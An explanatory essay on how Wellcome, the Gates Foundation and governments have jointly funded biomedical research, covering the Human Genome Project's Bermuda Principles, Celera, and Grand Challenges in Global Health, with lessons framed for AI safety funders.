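# How Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and governments have funded biomedical work together, and what this teaches AI safety funders

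## Who funds biomedical research jointly, and the forms the money takes

Wellcome, a charity in London, and the Gates Foundation, in Seattle, have repeatedly shared the cost of large biomedical programmes with national governments. Wellcome began in the early 1990s with the sequencing of the human genome. The Gates Foundation began after 2000 and has worked mostly on the diseases of poor countries. The programmes include a British database of volunteers' health records, malaria drugs, vaccines against epidemic diseases and the attempt to eradicate polio.

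This history is useful to people who fund AI safety research because private donors and governments both pay for work in that field too. Anyone who funds research jointly has to settle who picks the problems and the researchers, and what happens if a partner withdraws.

Co-funding means two or more funders paying for one programme under agreed terms. These arrangements vary widely, and much of the variation comes from where each funder gets its money.

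### The funders

Wellcome was founded in 1936 under the will of Henry Wellcome, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur. It was first funded by dividends from his drug company, which it eventually sold, according to DevelopmentAid's *Top grantees and funding priorities of the Wellcome Trust*. It has since relied on investments, and describes its portfolio, worth £39.9 billion in September 2025, as its sole source of funds. It spent £1.9 billion on its mission in the year to that month, the third year of its ten-year plan to spend £16 billion.

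Wellcome's ordinary income does not cover its spending. In the year to September 2024, the charity took in £569 million, none of it from donations, and spent £1.63 billion, according to the Charity Commission's *Wellcome Trust* register entry. Investment gains of £1.56 billion more than covered the difference.

Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates founded the Gates Foundation in 2000 with an annual budget of $1 billion. According to its *25th Anniversary Fact Sheet*, the couple had given it $60.2 billion by the end of 2024, and the investor Warren Buffett had added $43.3 billion. Unlike Henry Wellcome, who died long ago, Bill Gates still chairs his foundation and adds money to it. He is also the trustee of the separate trust that holds the endowment. The foundation says that having a separate trust keeps its programme work apart from its investment decisions.

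Research is only part of what the Gates Foundation funds. Of the $8.47 billion it gave in charitable support in 2025, its *Annual Report 2025* lists $749 million for polio, $474 million for immunization, $189 million for vaccine development and $847 million for work inside the United States, much of it on schools. Chief financial officer Carolyn Ainslie explains in the report that there is no single line for research and development because the foundation spreads that spending across everything it does, so claims about its total research funding need some care.

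The two government medical research agencies that matter most here are the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and its much smaller British counterpart, the Medical Research Council (MRC), which is now part of UK Research and Innovation. Both rely heavily on panels of scientists to judge which applications deserve money.

Aid ministries are another part of government. Britain runs its aid through the foreign ministry, and Germany has a separate development ministry. The United States had the US Agency for International Development until the Trump administration dissolved it, as Al Jazeera reported in *US led ‘historic’ foreign aid decline in 2025 amid Trump cuts*. Aid ministries mostly pay for health care in poorer countries, and they fund research when it might yield a drug or vaccine those countries need.

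### Endowments, appropriations and aid budgets

An endowment is a stock of invested wealth whose returns, and sometimes capital, pay for grants. Its trustees can move quickly because they don't need a legislature's approval. They can also wait, whereas a government department that left much of its budget unspent would have trouble keeping the money. Wellcome's charitable spending fell from £1.1 billion to £638 million in 2017/18, which its then director, Jeremy Farrar, attributed to a lack of large new commitments that year, as Civil Society reported in *Wellcome Trust posts 13.4 per cent return on its £25.9bn portfolio*. Spending was back at £1.13 billion the following year.

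Wellcome claimed in its 2019 annual report that doing without public funding lets it take risks that governments would find harder to take. This is a funder describing itself, but the claim is plausible because Wellcome's governors don't lose votes when a project fails. The absence of voters also weakens accountability. Wellcome answers to its governors, a charity regulator and the law, but nobody outside can vote the governors out for funding research on the wrong disease.

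A yearly appropriation is money that a legislature votes to let a department or agency spend in a given year. The sums can be far larger than any foundation's, and elected politicians and public auditors oversee the spending. An agency can promise a scientist five years of support, but funding for the later years usually depends on later votes.

A government may not pay out money even after its legislature has appropriated it, so it is a mistake for a partner to treat an appropriation as money received. The US Congress kept appropriating steady sums for HIV programmes abroad, yet US payments fell from $6.7 billion in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025*, by the health policy organisation KFF. For family planning, the Trump administration went further and permanently cancelled more than $550 million that Congress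 had appropriated, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for Global Family Planning Fell 43% in 2025*.

Those two examples come from aid budgets, which legislatures also generally vote on each year. Unlike other budgets, an aid budget has to benefit poorer countries, and it usually serves the donor's foreign policy as well. Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) notes that Japan, for instance, treats global health as an instrument of diplomacy. Ministers can promise aid for several years at a time, and the United Nations has a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income. Four countries exceeded it in 2025, according to the OECD (2026), the organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the aid statistics. The people who lose when a ministry cuts aid can't vote in the country that cut it, which must be part of why aid is so easy to cut.

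### The forms of co-funding

All the examples in this table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel funding | Each funder pays its own grantees but follows a shared plan or shared rules | Two research councils each pay laboratories at home, and all the laboratories publish their data weekly |
| Matched fund | Each partner pays in a fixed ratio | A ministry adds one pound to every pound a charity spends on fellowships |
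| Pooled fund | Contributions go into one account, which a common board spends | Five donors pay into one account, and a nine-member board votes on each vaccine grant |
| Earmarking | A funder requires that its contribution go only to a purpose it names | A donor gives a lung-disease fund $5 million for tuberculosis alone |
| Replenishment | A periodic fundraising round in which donors pledge for the next few years | Donors meet every fourth year and pledge enough to run a clinic programme until the next meeting |
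| Push funding | Pays for research in advance | A foundation gives a company $20 million to run a trial, whatever the result |
| Pull funding | Pays only on delivery of a product | A ministry promises $200 million to the first company that delivers a working test |

A single programme can combine several of these forms. For example, a pooled fund may depend on replenishments, accept some earmarked contributions and spend all its money on push funding. With push funding, the funder loses its money if the drug doesn't work, whereas with pull funding the developer does. Small companies and universities often can't absorb that loss, so pull funding alone tends to attract firms that already have capital.

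### Four powers

Contributing money to a joint programme gives a funder a say over it, but that say can cover several different things, which are useful to distinguish.

Priority-setting power, or control of the agenda, is the ability to decide which problems are funded at all. If a programme covers malaria but not snakebite, even the best snakebite researcher cannot get a grant from it. Choosing grantees comes afterwards. A funder can set the agenda and leave the choice of grantees entirely to a panel of scientists, while a government can accept someone else's agenda but insist that the grantees work in its own universities.

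Funders may also attach conditions to a grant, such as requiring grantees to publish data quickly, report milestones or accept equitable access terms, which are meant to ensure that people in poorer countries can get the resulting product at an affordable price. Conditions set out in a licence or data policy can stay in force for many years after the grant ends.

Finally, a funder has the power to leave, and a written promise may not prevent it. In 2006 Buffett wrote to the Gateses that he was "irrevocably committing" to yearly gifts of shares throughout his lifetime, so long as at least one of them stayed alive and active in running the foundation. In July 2026 he gave the foundation nothing, although Bill Gates was still directing it. Under Buffett's old schedule, it had been due nearly $4.5 billion that month, as the Financial Express reported in *Warren Buffett leaves Gates Foundation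 out of annual charity gifts*. He had given the foundation nearly $48 billion since 2006.

### Why the share of money and the share of control differ

Suppose three funders set up a pooled fund of $100 million a year. A large ministry, A, pays $60 million. A foundation, B, pays $30 million. A small ministry, C, pays $10 million.

If each funder has one vote and a simple majority decides, B and C can together outvote A and spend its $60 million on things it opposed. If votes are proportional to contributions instead, A wins every vote alone, and B's $30 million gives it a seat but no power to change a decision. If votes are proportional but a decision needs two thirds of them, A can no longer act alone. It can pass a decision with B (90% of the votes) or with C (70%), while B and C together (40%) can't pass anything. C's support is therefore as useful to A as B's, although C contributed only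 a third as much.

The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, quantifies this by counting how often each member is critical, meaning that a combination of members that can pass a decision would fail without it. Under the two-thirds rule, the combinations that can pass a decision are AB, AC and ABC. A is critical in all three, B only in AB and C only in AC, so A holds three of the five critical positions.

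| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the money | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Power with one vote each, simple majority | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Power with votes by money, simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Power with votes by money, two-thirds majority | 60% | 20% | 20% |

A funder that earmarks its contribution controls only the amount above what the board would have spent on that purpose anyway. Say the board would have spent $30 million on malaria, and A earmarks $20 million of its contribution for malaria. The board can count A's money towards the $30 million and add only $10 million from the rest of its funds, which leaves total malaria spending unchanged. If A had earmarked $40 million, malaria spending would have been $40 million, $10 million more than without the earmark.

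Voting power also doesn't reflect the threat of exit. The fund would lose a tenth of its money if C quit but more than half if A did, and B and C will consider this before outvoting A, whatever the rules allow. Some people who contribute no money also have influence. The secretariat, the permanent staff who run a partnership day to day, typically writes the papers the board votes on.

### The shock of 2025 and 2026

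For a decade the United States supplied around 35% of all health aid each year, according to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2025). In 2025, total aid from the main donor governments fell by 23.1% in real terms to $174.3 billion, the largest annual drop the OECD has recorded. Total US aid fell by 56.9% to $29.0 billion, and Germany became the largest donor for the first time, with $29.1 billion. Germany also cut its aid, as did Britain, France and Japan. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (June 2026) forecasts a further fall of 6.9% in 2026, with more to come by 2028.

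Estimates of the resulting fall in health aid differ. The OECD projects a fall of 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimates a fall of 12% in 2025 and another 5% in 2026, or about 16% over the two years, as Think Global Health reported in October 2026. The two bodies count different things. The OECD figure covers only aid that governments give directly, outside the core budgets of international bodies. It also assumes that each donor still divides its aid among sectors as it did in 2024, because the real breakdown for 2025 isn't due until December 2026. The institute also counts foundations and development banks, some of which increased their spending. Its figure is probably the better guide to total health aid, but it is preliminary too, and in August 2025 the institute had estimated that year's fall at 21%.

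Foundations did not replace the money governments cut. The institute estimates that the Gates Foundation raised its health spending by $249 million in 2026, while Britain cut $891 million and the United States another $668 million. The increase covered about a sixth of those cuts. Gates had already written in *My new deadline* in 2025 that no philanthropic organisation could make up the difference, and that the world would not eradicate polio without American money.

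The United States also left the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. President Trump signed the order on 20 January 2025, and the exit took effect on 22 January 2026 after the required year's notice, according to the *Fact Sheet* from the US health department (HHS). The US stopped funding WHO during the notice year, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), and left owing money. Stobbe and Shastri (2026), in *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO*, put the debt at over $130 million, while Bloomberg Government's *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million* (2026) gives about twice that.

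The Gates Foundation has also announced an exit, with much longer notice. In May 2025 Bill Gates said it would close permanently on 31 December 2045 and spend more than $200 billion before then, depending on markets and inflation. That sum includes the existing endowment as well as his future gifts. The endowment stood at about $77 billion at the time, and the 99% of his remaining fortune that he pledged was worth an estimated $107 billion, according to PBS's *Bill Gates pledges remaining fortune to Gates Foundation* (2025). Together those come to $184 billion, and investment growth has to supply the rest. Spread evenly over twenty years, $200 billion is $10 billion a year, somewhat above the $8.47 billion of 2025.

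The Gates Foundation was always going to close. Its first charter set the closure several decades after its founders' deaths, and by 2025 the rule was twenty years after Bill Gates's death, which the board then changed to a fixed date of 2045, as allAfrica reported in *Gates Foundation to Spend $200 Billion By 2045*. The board could presumably change the date again, but the foundation's partners would be unwise to count on an extension. A vaccine that enters early research in the 2030s may well need a new backer before it reaches a clinic.

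## Wellcome, the Sanger Centre and the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project worked out the order of the roughly 3 billion bases, or chemical units, that make up human DNA. It ran from 1990 to 2003, and laboratories in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and China took part. Two US agencies, the NIH and the Department of Energy, planned the project and expected to spend about $200 million a year on it for 15 years, with the NIH paying two dollars for every dollar from the department.

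The Human Genome Project's funders worked in parallel, with shared rules about data and about who would sequence what. Wellcome joined after the start, but it and the NIH together paid for 90% of the human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history that draws on archives and interviews with many of the participants.

### How Wellcome came in

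In the early 1990s, John Sulston, a biologist at the MRC's laboratory in Cambridge, asked Wellcome for money. He and Robert Waterston, at Washington University in St. Louis, had mapped the genome of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and were starting to sequence it. In its first decision in this field, Wellcome turned him down because the worm had no obvious use in medicine.

Then an American entrepreneur, Frederick Bourke, offered to back the two men in sequencing the human genome privately. Sulston and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure who ran the NIH's genome programme, wanted to keep the human sequence in public hands, and Watson urged Wellcome to step in. Wellcome could afford to because it had reorganised its shareholdings in the late 1980s, and Sulston and Waterston later recalled that it "needed some decent flagship projects".

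Wellcome and the MRC opened the Sanger Centre near Cambridge in 1993, with Sulston as director. The MRC paid for the worm work, and Wellcome paid for the human and yeast work, with some extra money from the NIH. Wellcome therefore never had to reverse its refusal to fund the worm work, but still benefited from it. Sulston's memoir, *The Common Thread* (2002), describes worm and yeast as the centre's leading projects, both for its scientific reputation and for its technology. Waterston's colleague Phil Green began writing assembly software when the worm sequencing started, and by the end of 1994 his program could assemble human DNA far better than earlier ones.

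Wellcome, meanwhile, was pressing for human sequence, the only work that would justify the campus it was building. Sulston thought it was too early to speed up much. Wellcome's test of medical relevance was reasonable for a medical charity, but it would have excluded the work that made its flagship possible. The test did no damage only because a government agency with a different test was funding the same laboratory.

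### The Bermuda meeting

In 1996 about 99% of the human genome was still unsequenced, and laboratories were starting to compete for pieces of it. Wellcome sponsored a meeting in Bermuda from 25 to 28 February to resolve this competition. It invited about 50 people, mostly scientists and officials from the funding agencies. Michael Morgan, who ran research projects at Wellcome, was the host. The organisers chose Bermuda as more neutral ground than Britain or the United States, though Wellcome's money and the location in a British colony still made the event look Anglo-American.

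The main dispute was about when laboratories should release their data. Biologists normally did so when they published a paper. Since 1992 the two US agencies had required release within six months, which left time for checking and for patent applications. But since late 1994 the worm researchers Sulston and Waterston had been putting even unchecked sequence on their laboratories' websites.

They asked everyone else to do the same. Sequencing machines of the time read DNA in short fragments. Software joined the overlapping fragments into longer stretches, or assemblies, and staff then spent much longer closing gaps and correcting mistakes. What became the Bermuda Principles set a different rule for each stage:

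- Assemblies of more than 1,000 bases would go onto the laboratory's own website, "preferably daily" in the draft that Sulston wrote on a whiteboard. Shorter ones were too likely to be wrong.
- Finished sequence, with notes on the genes in it, would go to the public databases immediately.

A second meeting in Bermuda in 1997 raised the threshold to 2,000 bases and defined finished sequence as having no more than one error in 10,000 bases.

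Daily release let laboratories see what the others had done, so they could avoid repeating it and catch each other's errors. It also kept the big centres from studying their own data before anyone else could.

Patents were the more contentious reason. Several companies were applying for patents on fragments of genes whose function nobody knew, as the NIH itself had done in 1991. Publishing a sequence makes it much harder for anyone to claim it as a new invention. The drug company Merck had already paid Waterston's laboratory to publish gene fragments for this reason. The people in Bermuda did not oppose all gene patents, and many of them hoped that open data would lead to more patents on real inventions, such as drugs and tests.

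The published Principles were less strict than the version on the whiteboard. They called for release "as soon as possible" and mentioned daily release only as something that would happen "in some centres". Laboratories' actual practice was looser still. A month before the meeting, the Sanger Centre, then the largest sequencing laboratory in the world, was updating its site weekly, and in 1997 some laboratories were releasing data only every quarter.

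### The dissenters and the vote

Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington who had helped to plan the project, boycotted the meeting. He supported open access and had no interest in patenting sequences. But he thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine had been working properly, and he resented what he called an "unwise conversion of a technical issue into a moral one".

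Craig Venter, who then ran a non-profit sequencing institute in Maryland, made a similar case in *Science* with his colleague Mark Adams. They did not mind some centres publishing every night, but they objected to imposing the practice on every laboratory because they thought scientists should be cautious about releasing unreviewed data.

Sulston replied that the daily data were a pre-release, which the Sanger Centre labelled as incomplete and people used at their own risk, and that the finished data would be as good as ever. This answers the worry about misleading other scientists fairly well, but it doesn't really address the complaint about compulsion. A small laboratory with a broken machine had more to fear from releasing its data every night than Sulston did.

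The meeting's agreement may not have been unanimous. There was a show of hands, and Wellcome's official report said that all the participants voted in favour. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson at the NIH, wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one part of his notes and "I think we agreed" in another. Morgan remembered some dissent. Olson didn't believe there had even been a majority, though he wasn't in the room. People also disagree about whether Venter stayed to the end.

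Most participants probably did raise their hands, but they voted "on a personal basis", and the German, French and Japanese delegates had to consult their governments at home. Collins later said that most people there had no authority to commit their funders, and that he wasn't sure he had it himself.

### How two funders got everyone else to comply

The show of hands wasn't binding, so the NIH and Wellcome had to enforce the Principles by other means, all of which depended on their share of the funding. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the two could have sequenced the whole genome without partners. The project would have lost some capacity and goodwill if Germany or Japan had left, but a German or Japanese laboratory that had to leave would have lost its place in the most prominent project in biology.

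The funders started with their own grantees. Wellcome made the Principles a condition of its human sequencing grants in 1996, which was easy because its main grantee had largely written them. The NIH added a version to its pilot grants on 9 April 1996. It could require grantees to release data, but it couldn't simply forbid patents, because the US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives universities and other grantees the first right to patent what they invent with public money. Instead, the NIH told grantees that raw sequence was unsuitable for patenting and that it would monitor whether they patented it. Grantees seem to have complied voluntarily on patents.

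The Department of Energy followed, and was complying with nightly release by 1998, although Aristides Patrinos, who ran its biological research, was sceptical of the policy. He recalled that if the department had protested, the NIH "could have very easily ignored us".

Foreign governments were harder to persuade. In the United States, an inventor could apply for a patent up to a year after publication. Many other countries had no such grace period, so the same rule could prevent a patent there on a well-understood and useful gene. American officials still had a reason to insist on it. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, recalled that some political support in Washington had at first depended on foreign laboratories following the rule.

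The most serious conflict was in Germany. Its research ministry had promised early access to eight drug and chemical companies, which paid for a patenting and licensing agency but not for any sequencing. German laboratories could keep their data confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had three months' access before the data became public. In March 1997 Collins and Patrinos wrote to the ministry that if this continued, Germany would by definition not be taking part in the project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly DM20 million (about $12 million) unless he could publish immediately. The ministry called a meeting in Bonn that May and invited the main American and British figures, but none of them came.

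By the 1998 Bermuda meeting, the ministry had exempted the sequencing laboratories from its policy, but it kept the policy for other German genome laboratories until 2004. In 2013 it said it couldn't trace a single patent directly to the arrangement.

In Japan, laboratories had three months to report finished sequence to a government agency, which then spent about three more months checking it. Collins, Patrinos and Morgan wrote in March 1998 that international cooperation might suffer if the delays continued. The agency had an unwritten understanding with Yoshiyuki Sakaki, the leading Japanese sequencer, that he could release his data, but it didn't adopt a new policy. Later that year Sakaki took charge of a new national programme that followed the Principles.

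France also never adopted a formal policy. Its national sequencing centre released its own data daily but couldn't promise the same for its work with outside partners, which didn't involve human DNA at the time. China's funders had to accept the rule before the country could join in 1999.

Most of these governments changed what their sequencing laboratories did but formally kept their patent policies. That was enough for the NIH and Wellcome, which needed the data and did not need a treaty. They did lose goodwill, however. Patrinos, who had signed both of the stern letters, later said that the Principles had sounded "like a declaration of war" to groups whose governments thought differently.

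### The limit on claims

The meetings in Bermuda also addressed which centre would sequence which part of the genome. Each centre listed the stretches it meant to sequence in a public index, so that others could work elsewhere. A laboratory could reserve a whole chromosome and then take years over it, so from 1997 a centre could claim only around three times as much sequence as it had released in the previous year.

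Suppose two centres, A and B, each release 10 million bases in a year. A later delivers everything it claims, while B falls well short.

| | Released in the previous year | Largest new claim | Share of the genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both centres, year 1 | 10 million | 30 million | 1% |
| A, year 2 | 30 million | 90 million | 3% |
| A, year 3 | 90 million | 270 million | 9% |
| B, year 2 | 12 million | 36 million | 1.2% |
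| B, year 3 | 15 million | 45 million | 1.5% |

After two years, A can claim six times as much as B, and no committee has had to judge which is better. A centre could claim a third of the genome at once only if it had released about 333 million bases the year before.

The limit depended on the sequence a centre had released, so a centre that withheld its data would also lose territory. This gave laboratories a selfish reason to follow the Principles. Waterston recalled that data didn't count if it "wasn't out there". At the annual meetings, each centre also had to compare what it had promised with what it had delivered, and Branscomb described the sanction as "punishment by public humiliation".

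The drawback is that the formula favoured whoever was already large. It multiplied past output by three, so the result was zero for a newcomer with good machines but no record.

### Celera and Wellcome's decision of May 1998

In May 1998 Venter announced that he was forming a company to sequence the human genome by 2001. It became Celera Genomics. His partner was Perkin-Elmer, which made the sequencing machines. Venter planned to skip the slow step of mapping, break up the whole genome at once and have computers put the pieces back in order. Celera would release data every quarter and sell subscriptions to its database. It also planned preliminary patents on more than 6,000 genes and full patents on a few hundred, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*

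Wellcome responded the same week by doubling the share of the genome it would pay to sequence at the Sanger Centre, from one sixth to one third. This added £110 million over seven years and brought its total for the project to £205 million, according to the Sanger Centre's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing*. Wellcome said that it was urgently reviewing whether patents based only on DNA sequence were credible, and that it was prepared to challenge them. It also planned to talk to the project's other members about sequencing up to half of the genome in Britain.

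Wellcome was already considering the Sanger Centre's request for money to speed up its work when the news about Celera broke, as yourgenome notes. This makes it less likely that Wellcome paid out of fear of Celera.

The idea of sequencing a third of the genome went back further. In September 1994, on a flight home, Waterston calculated that a laboratory like his or Sulston's could produce 200 million bases of nearly finished sequence a year for about $20 million. He and Sulston decided to propose sequencing a third of the genome each and leaving the final third to everyone else. Sulston put the case to Wellcome's director on 1 December 1994.

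That history also suggests that Celera influenced Wellcome's decision. Wellcome had known about the plan for more than three years, and by May 1998 it had still committed to only a sixth. In its announcement, it complained about a commercial venture that would delay the release of data and seek exclusive patent rights. Celera probably determined the timing, and the threat over patents probably made it easier for Wellcome to approve a sum it was already considering. It is hard to say whether Wellcome would have agreed to the full third without Celera.

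The quick decision is also slightly misleading evidence of how fast a foundation can move, because Wellcome already had the application.

### The reaction in Washington

Celera's announcement led to open calls to end federal funding for the project. Venter suggested to Collins that the public laboratories could sequence the mouse genome instead. On 16 and 17 June 1998, a committee of the House of Representatives held a hearing on whether Celera had made the government's programme redundant.

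Collins defended the programme partly by pointing to the Bermuda Principles. He argued that nothing obliged Celera to keep its promise of quarterly release, and that its shareholders might decide to stop giving data away. Olson disliked daily release, but at the hearing he criticised Venter's method because it would leave gaps in the sequence. The committee accepted that both efforts should continue.

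The Department of Energy was less committed. In 1998 Patrinos and others there considered a collaboration with Celera, but the idea came to nothing once Wellcome's leaders found out about it.

Sulston thought Wellcome's influence was very important between 1998 and 2000. He feared that if the project had been purely American, Celera's supporters in Congress might have managed to suppress the NIH's views. He was an interested party, and he was describing a fear rather than something that happened, but his reasoning is sound. Congress could cut the NIH's budget but not Wellcome's, and Wellcome was paying for a third of the genome, so Congress could have shrunk the public effort but not shut it down completely.

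Celera's effect on the schedule is much clearer than its effect on Wellcome's funding. In February 1999 the five largest centres met in Houston: the Sanger Centre, Waterston's laboratory, the Whitehead Institute at MIT, Baylor College of Medicine and the Department of Energy's institute. Collins wanted a rough draft of the whole genome within little more than a year. Waterston feared this would derail work that was on course to finish about half the genome by the end of 2000. Sulston sided with Collins, partly because publishing a draft would prevent the sequence itself from being patented, and Waterston came to agree.

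The smaller laboratories lost out as a result. The NIH gave $81.6 million over ten months to just three centres, and five American laboratories from the pilot programme seemed to be left out. The foreign partners heard about the new deadline only after it was fixed. Rosenthal, who had risked his career to get the German government to accept the Principles, told *Science* the announcement gave the impression that his group wasn't needed. At a meeting in May 1999 Collins apologised, but he also said that Congress was under real pressure to close the project and that most of the money had to go to a few big centres. The French, German and Japanese groups kept their claims to parts of certain chromosomes only as long as they could keep up.

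The Sanger Centre was the only one of the five laboratories outside the United States. Sulston attributed its inclusion to its size, so Wellcome's decision to put so much money into a single centre had given Britain a place in the group that Germany, France and Japan didn't have.

To keep pace with Celera, the public centres spent some of the new money on the same machines Celera was using, which cost $300,000 each and were made by its parent company, Perkin-Elmer. Perkin-Elmer's chief executive later told *Forbes* that Celera's launch had set off an arms race in which everyone, including the government, had to buy his company's equipment.

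### The truce and what followed

Under pressure from the White House, the two sides agreed to finish together, in a deal brokered by Patrinos. On 26 June 2000, President Clinton, with Collins and Venter beside him, and Prime Minister Tony Blair, in London, announced that both sides had completed a first survey of the genome. Blair mentioned Celera in his speech but not the Sanger Centre. Sulston and his colleagues were "a bit outraged", but Wellcome's official line was to be cheerful.

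Both groups published drafts in 2001. Celera had used the public project's data in its draft, and scientists argued for years about how much it had needed that data. Celera never released its own data quarterly, and most users needed an expensive subscription to see more than a small part of it. The flood of patents that the public side had feared didn't come. Venter received only 15 DNA patents connected with human sequencing, mostly from his years at the non-profit institute.

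The best evidence on whether openness helped is a 2013 study by the economist Heidi Williams, which Maxson Jones and colleagues describe. Williams compared genes that first appeared under the Bermuda Principles with genes that Celera had sequenced first and kept behind its restrictions. The open genes had 20% to 30% more scientific citations and had led to more diagnostic tests by a similar margin. This supports public release over a paid database. It doesn't show whether laboratories needed to release data every day, because monthly release would also have done better than Celera's restrictions. Maxson Jones and colleagues doubt that daily release was necessary.

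The public project finished in 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule. Wellcome always treated the centre as a long-term institution, and its 1998 commitment covered seven years, so the funding continued after the project ended. The European Bioinformatics Institute, which runs one of the three main public DNA databases, had opened next door in the 1990s, and the MRC had moved its own gene-mapping programme to the site. Wellcome still funds the centre, now called the Wellcome Sanger Institute.

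In 2003 Wellcome also convened a meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, to extend the Bermuda Principles to other large projects that produce data for everyone to use. The participants still asked for rapid release but no longer insisted on daily release. They also asked scientists who used the data to properly credit its producers. In most cases nobody could formally enforce these requests, so the new projects had to rely on peer pressure and courtesy.

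## Grand Challenges in Global Health

Grand Challenges in Global Health was a programme to develop vaccines, drugs and other tools for poor countries. The Gates Foundation paid nearly all of the cost, and Wellcome paid about 6%. Wellcome played a much larger part in the Human Genome Project, where it was one of two funders that could set terms for everyone else.

Bill Gates announced the programme in Davos in January 2003 with a grant of $200 million. The money went to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a charity that the US Congress established to raise private money for work that supports the NIH. According to the Gates Foundation's *$200 Million Grant to Accelerate Research on "Grand Challenges" in Global Health*, the NIH offered scientific advice and agreed to identify related work that the government could fund, such as training and follow-up grants. The NIH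 did not pay for the programme's grants.

### How 1,048 ideas became 14 challenges

The Gates Foundation wanted to start with a list of problems and then look for researchers. It modeled the list on the unsolved problems in mathematics that David Hilbert had compiled a century earlier. A scientific board of 20 people from 13 countries chose the problems. Harold Varmus, a Nobel laureate and former director of the NIH, chaired the board.

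*Grand Challenges in Global Health* (Varmus et al., *Science*, 2003) describes the process. The board advertised for ideas on 1 May 2003, and by 20 July scientists and institutions in 75 countries had sent in 1,048. An executive committee then merged the well-regarded ideas that overlapped. Its members were Varmus; Richard Klausner, who ran global health at the Gates Foundation; and Elias Zerhouni, the director of the NIH. In August the full board met for two days, heard a short presentation on each candidate and made all its decisions by oral consensus. With so little time and so many people, the three who had prepared the options must have had considerable influence over the result.

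A grand challenge also had to be a specific scientific or technical advance that would remove a known obstacle to better health in poor countries. "Malnutrition" and "lack of access to medical care" were too broad. This definition also ruled out exploratory research, and the board decided that building laboratories and training programmes in poor countries was outside the programme's scope.

Six of the 14 challenges concerned vaccines, including how to make ones that need no refrigeration. The others covered disease-carrying insects, more nutritious crops, drug resistance, latent infections and cheaper ways to measure health.

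Most of the list was about infectious disease. Varmus and colleagues explained that infections account for the widest health gaps between rich and poor countries, and that their causes are well known, which makes the obstacles easier to describe. The second reason is a little worrying, because a disease could miss the list if scientists understood it poorly, however many people it killed. The board said it would hold workshops on chronic diseases and on living conditions, and might add challenges later.

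### Who paid

More than 1,500 research teams sent letters of intent. The programme invited just over 400 of them to submit full proposals, and seven panels with more than 150 experts assessed these, according to the Gates Foundation's *Announcement to Awards*. In May 2005 the foundation added $250 million, which Gates said would support more of the high-quality proposals.

A month later the programme offered 43 grants worth $436.6 million (Gates Foundation, *Grand Challenges in Global Health Initiative Selects 43 Groundbreaking Research Projects*). Wellcome and the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), Canada's government agency for health research, joined as funders at the same time. Grants averaged about $10 million and ranged from $662,000 for a nasal hepatitis B vaccine in Spain to $19.7 million for an HIV vaccine project in London. The programme later supported a 44th project.

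| | Contribution | Share of the money | On the board when it chose the 14 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | $450 million | 93% | Yes, including the executive committee |
| Wellcome | $27.1 million | 6% | No |
| CIHR | $4.5 million | 1% | No |
| NIH | None | 0% | Yes, including the executive committee |

The heads of Wellcome and CIHR were on the board by the time the grants were awarded in 2005, but the agenda had been public since October 2003. They therefore had some say in how the programme ran, but could not choose which problems it would address. The NIH had helped set the agenda but did not pay for any of the grants.

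The Gates Foundation's extra $250 million probably affected more applicants than any decision about a single proposal. Without it, the three funders would have had $231.6 million, enough for about 23 average-sized grants instead of 43.

### Who had the last word on awards

The programme's leaders described the board's powers differently. Klausner wrote in *Foundations and Research Decisions*, a letter to *The Scientist*, that an independent board of scientific experts would make all the grant decisions. Varmus recruited members on the same understanding. But according to the October 2003 *Science* article, which both men signed, the board would only "make recommendations" to the FNIH, which would make the awards.

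The full board seems to have had less to do with the awards than either version implied. According to the Gates Foundation, after the expert panels commented, the executive committee and staff from the FNIH and the Gates Foundation reviewed the projects and recommended which should go forward to negotiations. That account does not include a vote by all 20 board members.

The organisation that held the money for a grant probably had the final legal say over it. According to Grand Challenges in Global Health's *Background on the Initiative and Research Projects*, the FNIH managed $200 million of the Gates Foundation's contribution. The other managers were the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and CIHR. Presumably the Gates Foundation managed its remaining $250 million itself, and Wellcome and CIHR managed their own contributions.

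The full board therefore had its clearest power over the agenda, while a small committee and the funders' staff controlled the awards. The foundation's seat on that committee belonged to the post Klausner held, and the Gates Foundation's *Scientific Board* page lists his successor, Tachi Yamada, as a member. With a committee seat, staff involved in the review and 93% of the money, the foundation could surely have stopped any grant it strongly opposed, but there is no sign in these accounts that it overruled the scientists.

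### Whether Gates influenced the NIH

The early worry was that the NIH would have too much influence over Gates's money. In a 2003 opinion article in *The Scientist*, *Keep Philanthropic Funding Distinct*, Fitzpatrick praised the gift but objected to the programme's reliance on the NIH. Klausner replied that the FNIH was only the administrator and that just two or three of the board's 20 members worked for the NIH.

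He was right that there were three: Zerhouni, Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute for infectious diseases, and Gerald Keusch, who ran the centre for international research. But the NIH had more influence than that count suggests, because Zerhouni held one of the three seats on the executive committee and the chairman was a former NIH director. The board's independence was also overstated, since Klausner himself sat on it.

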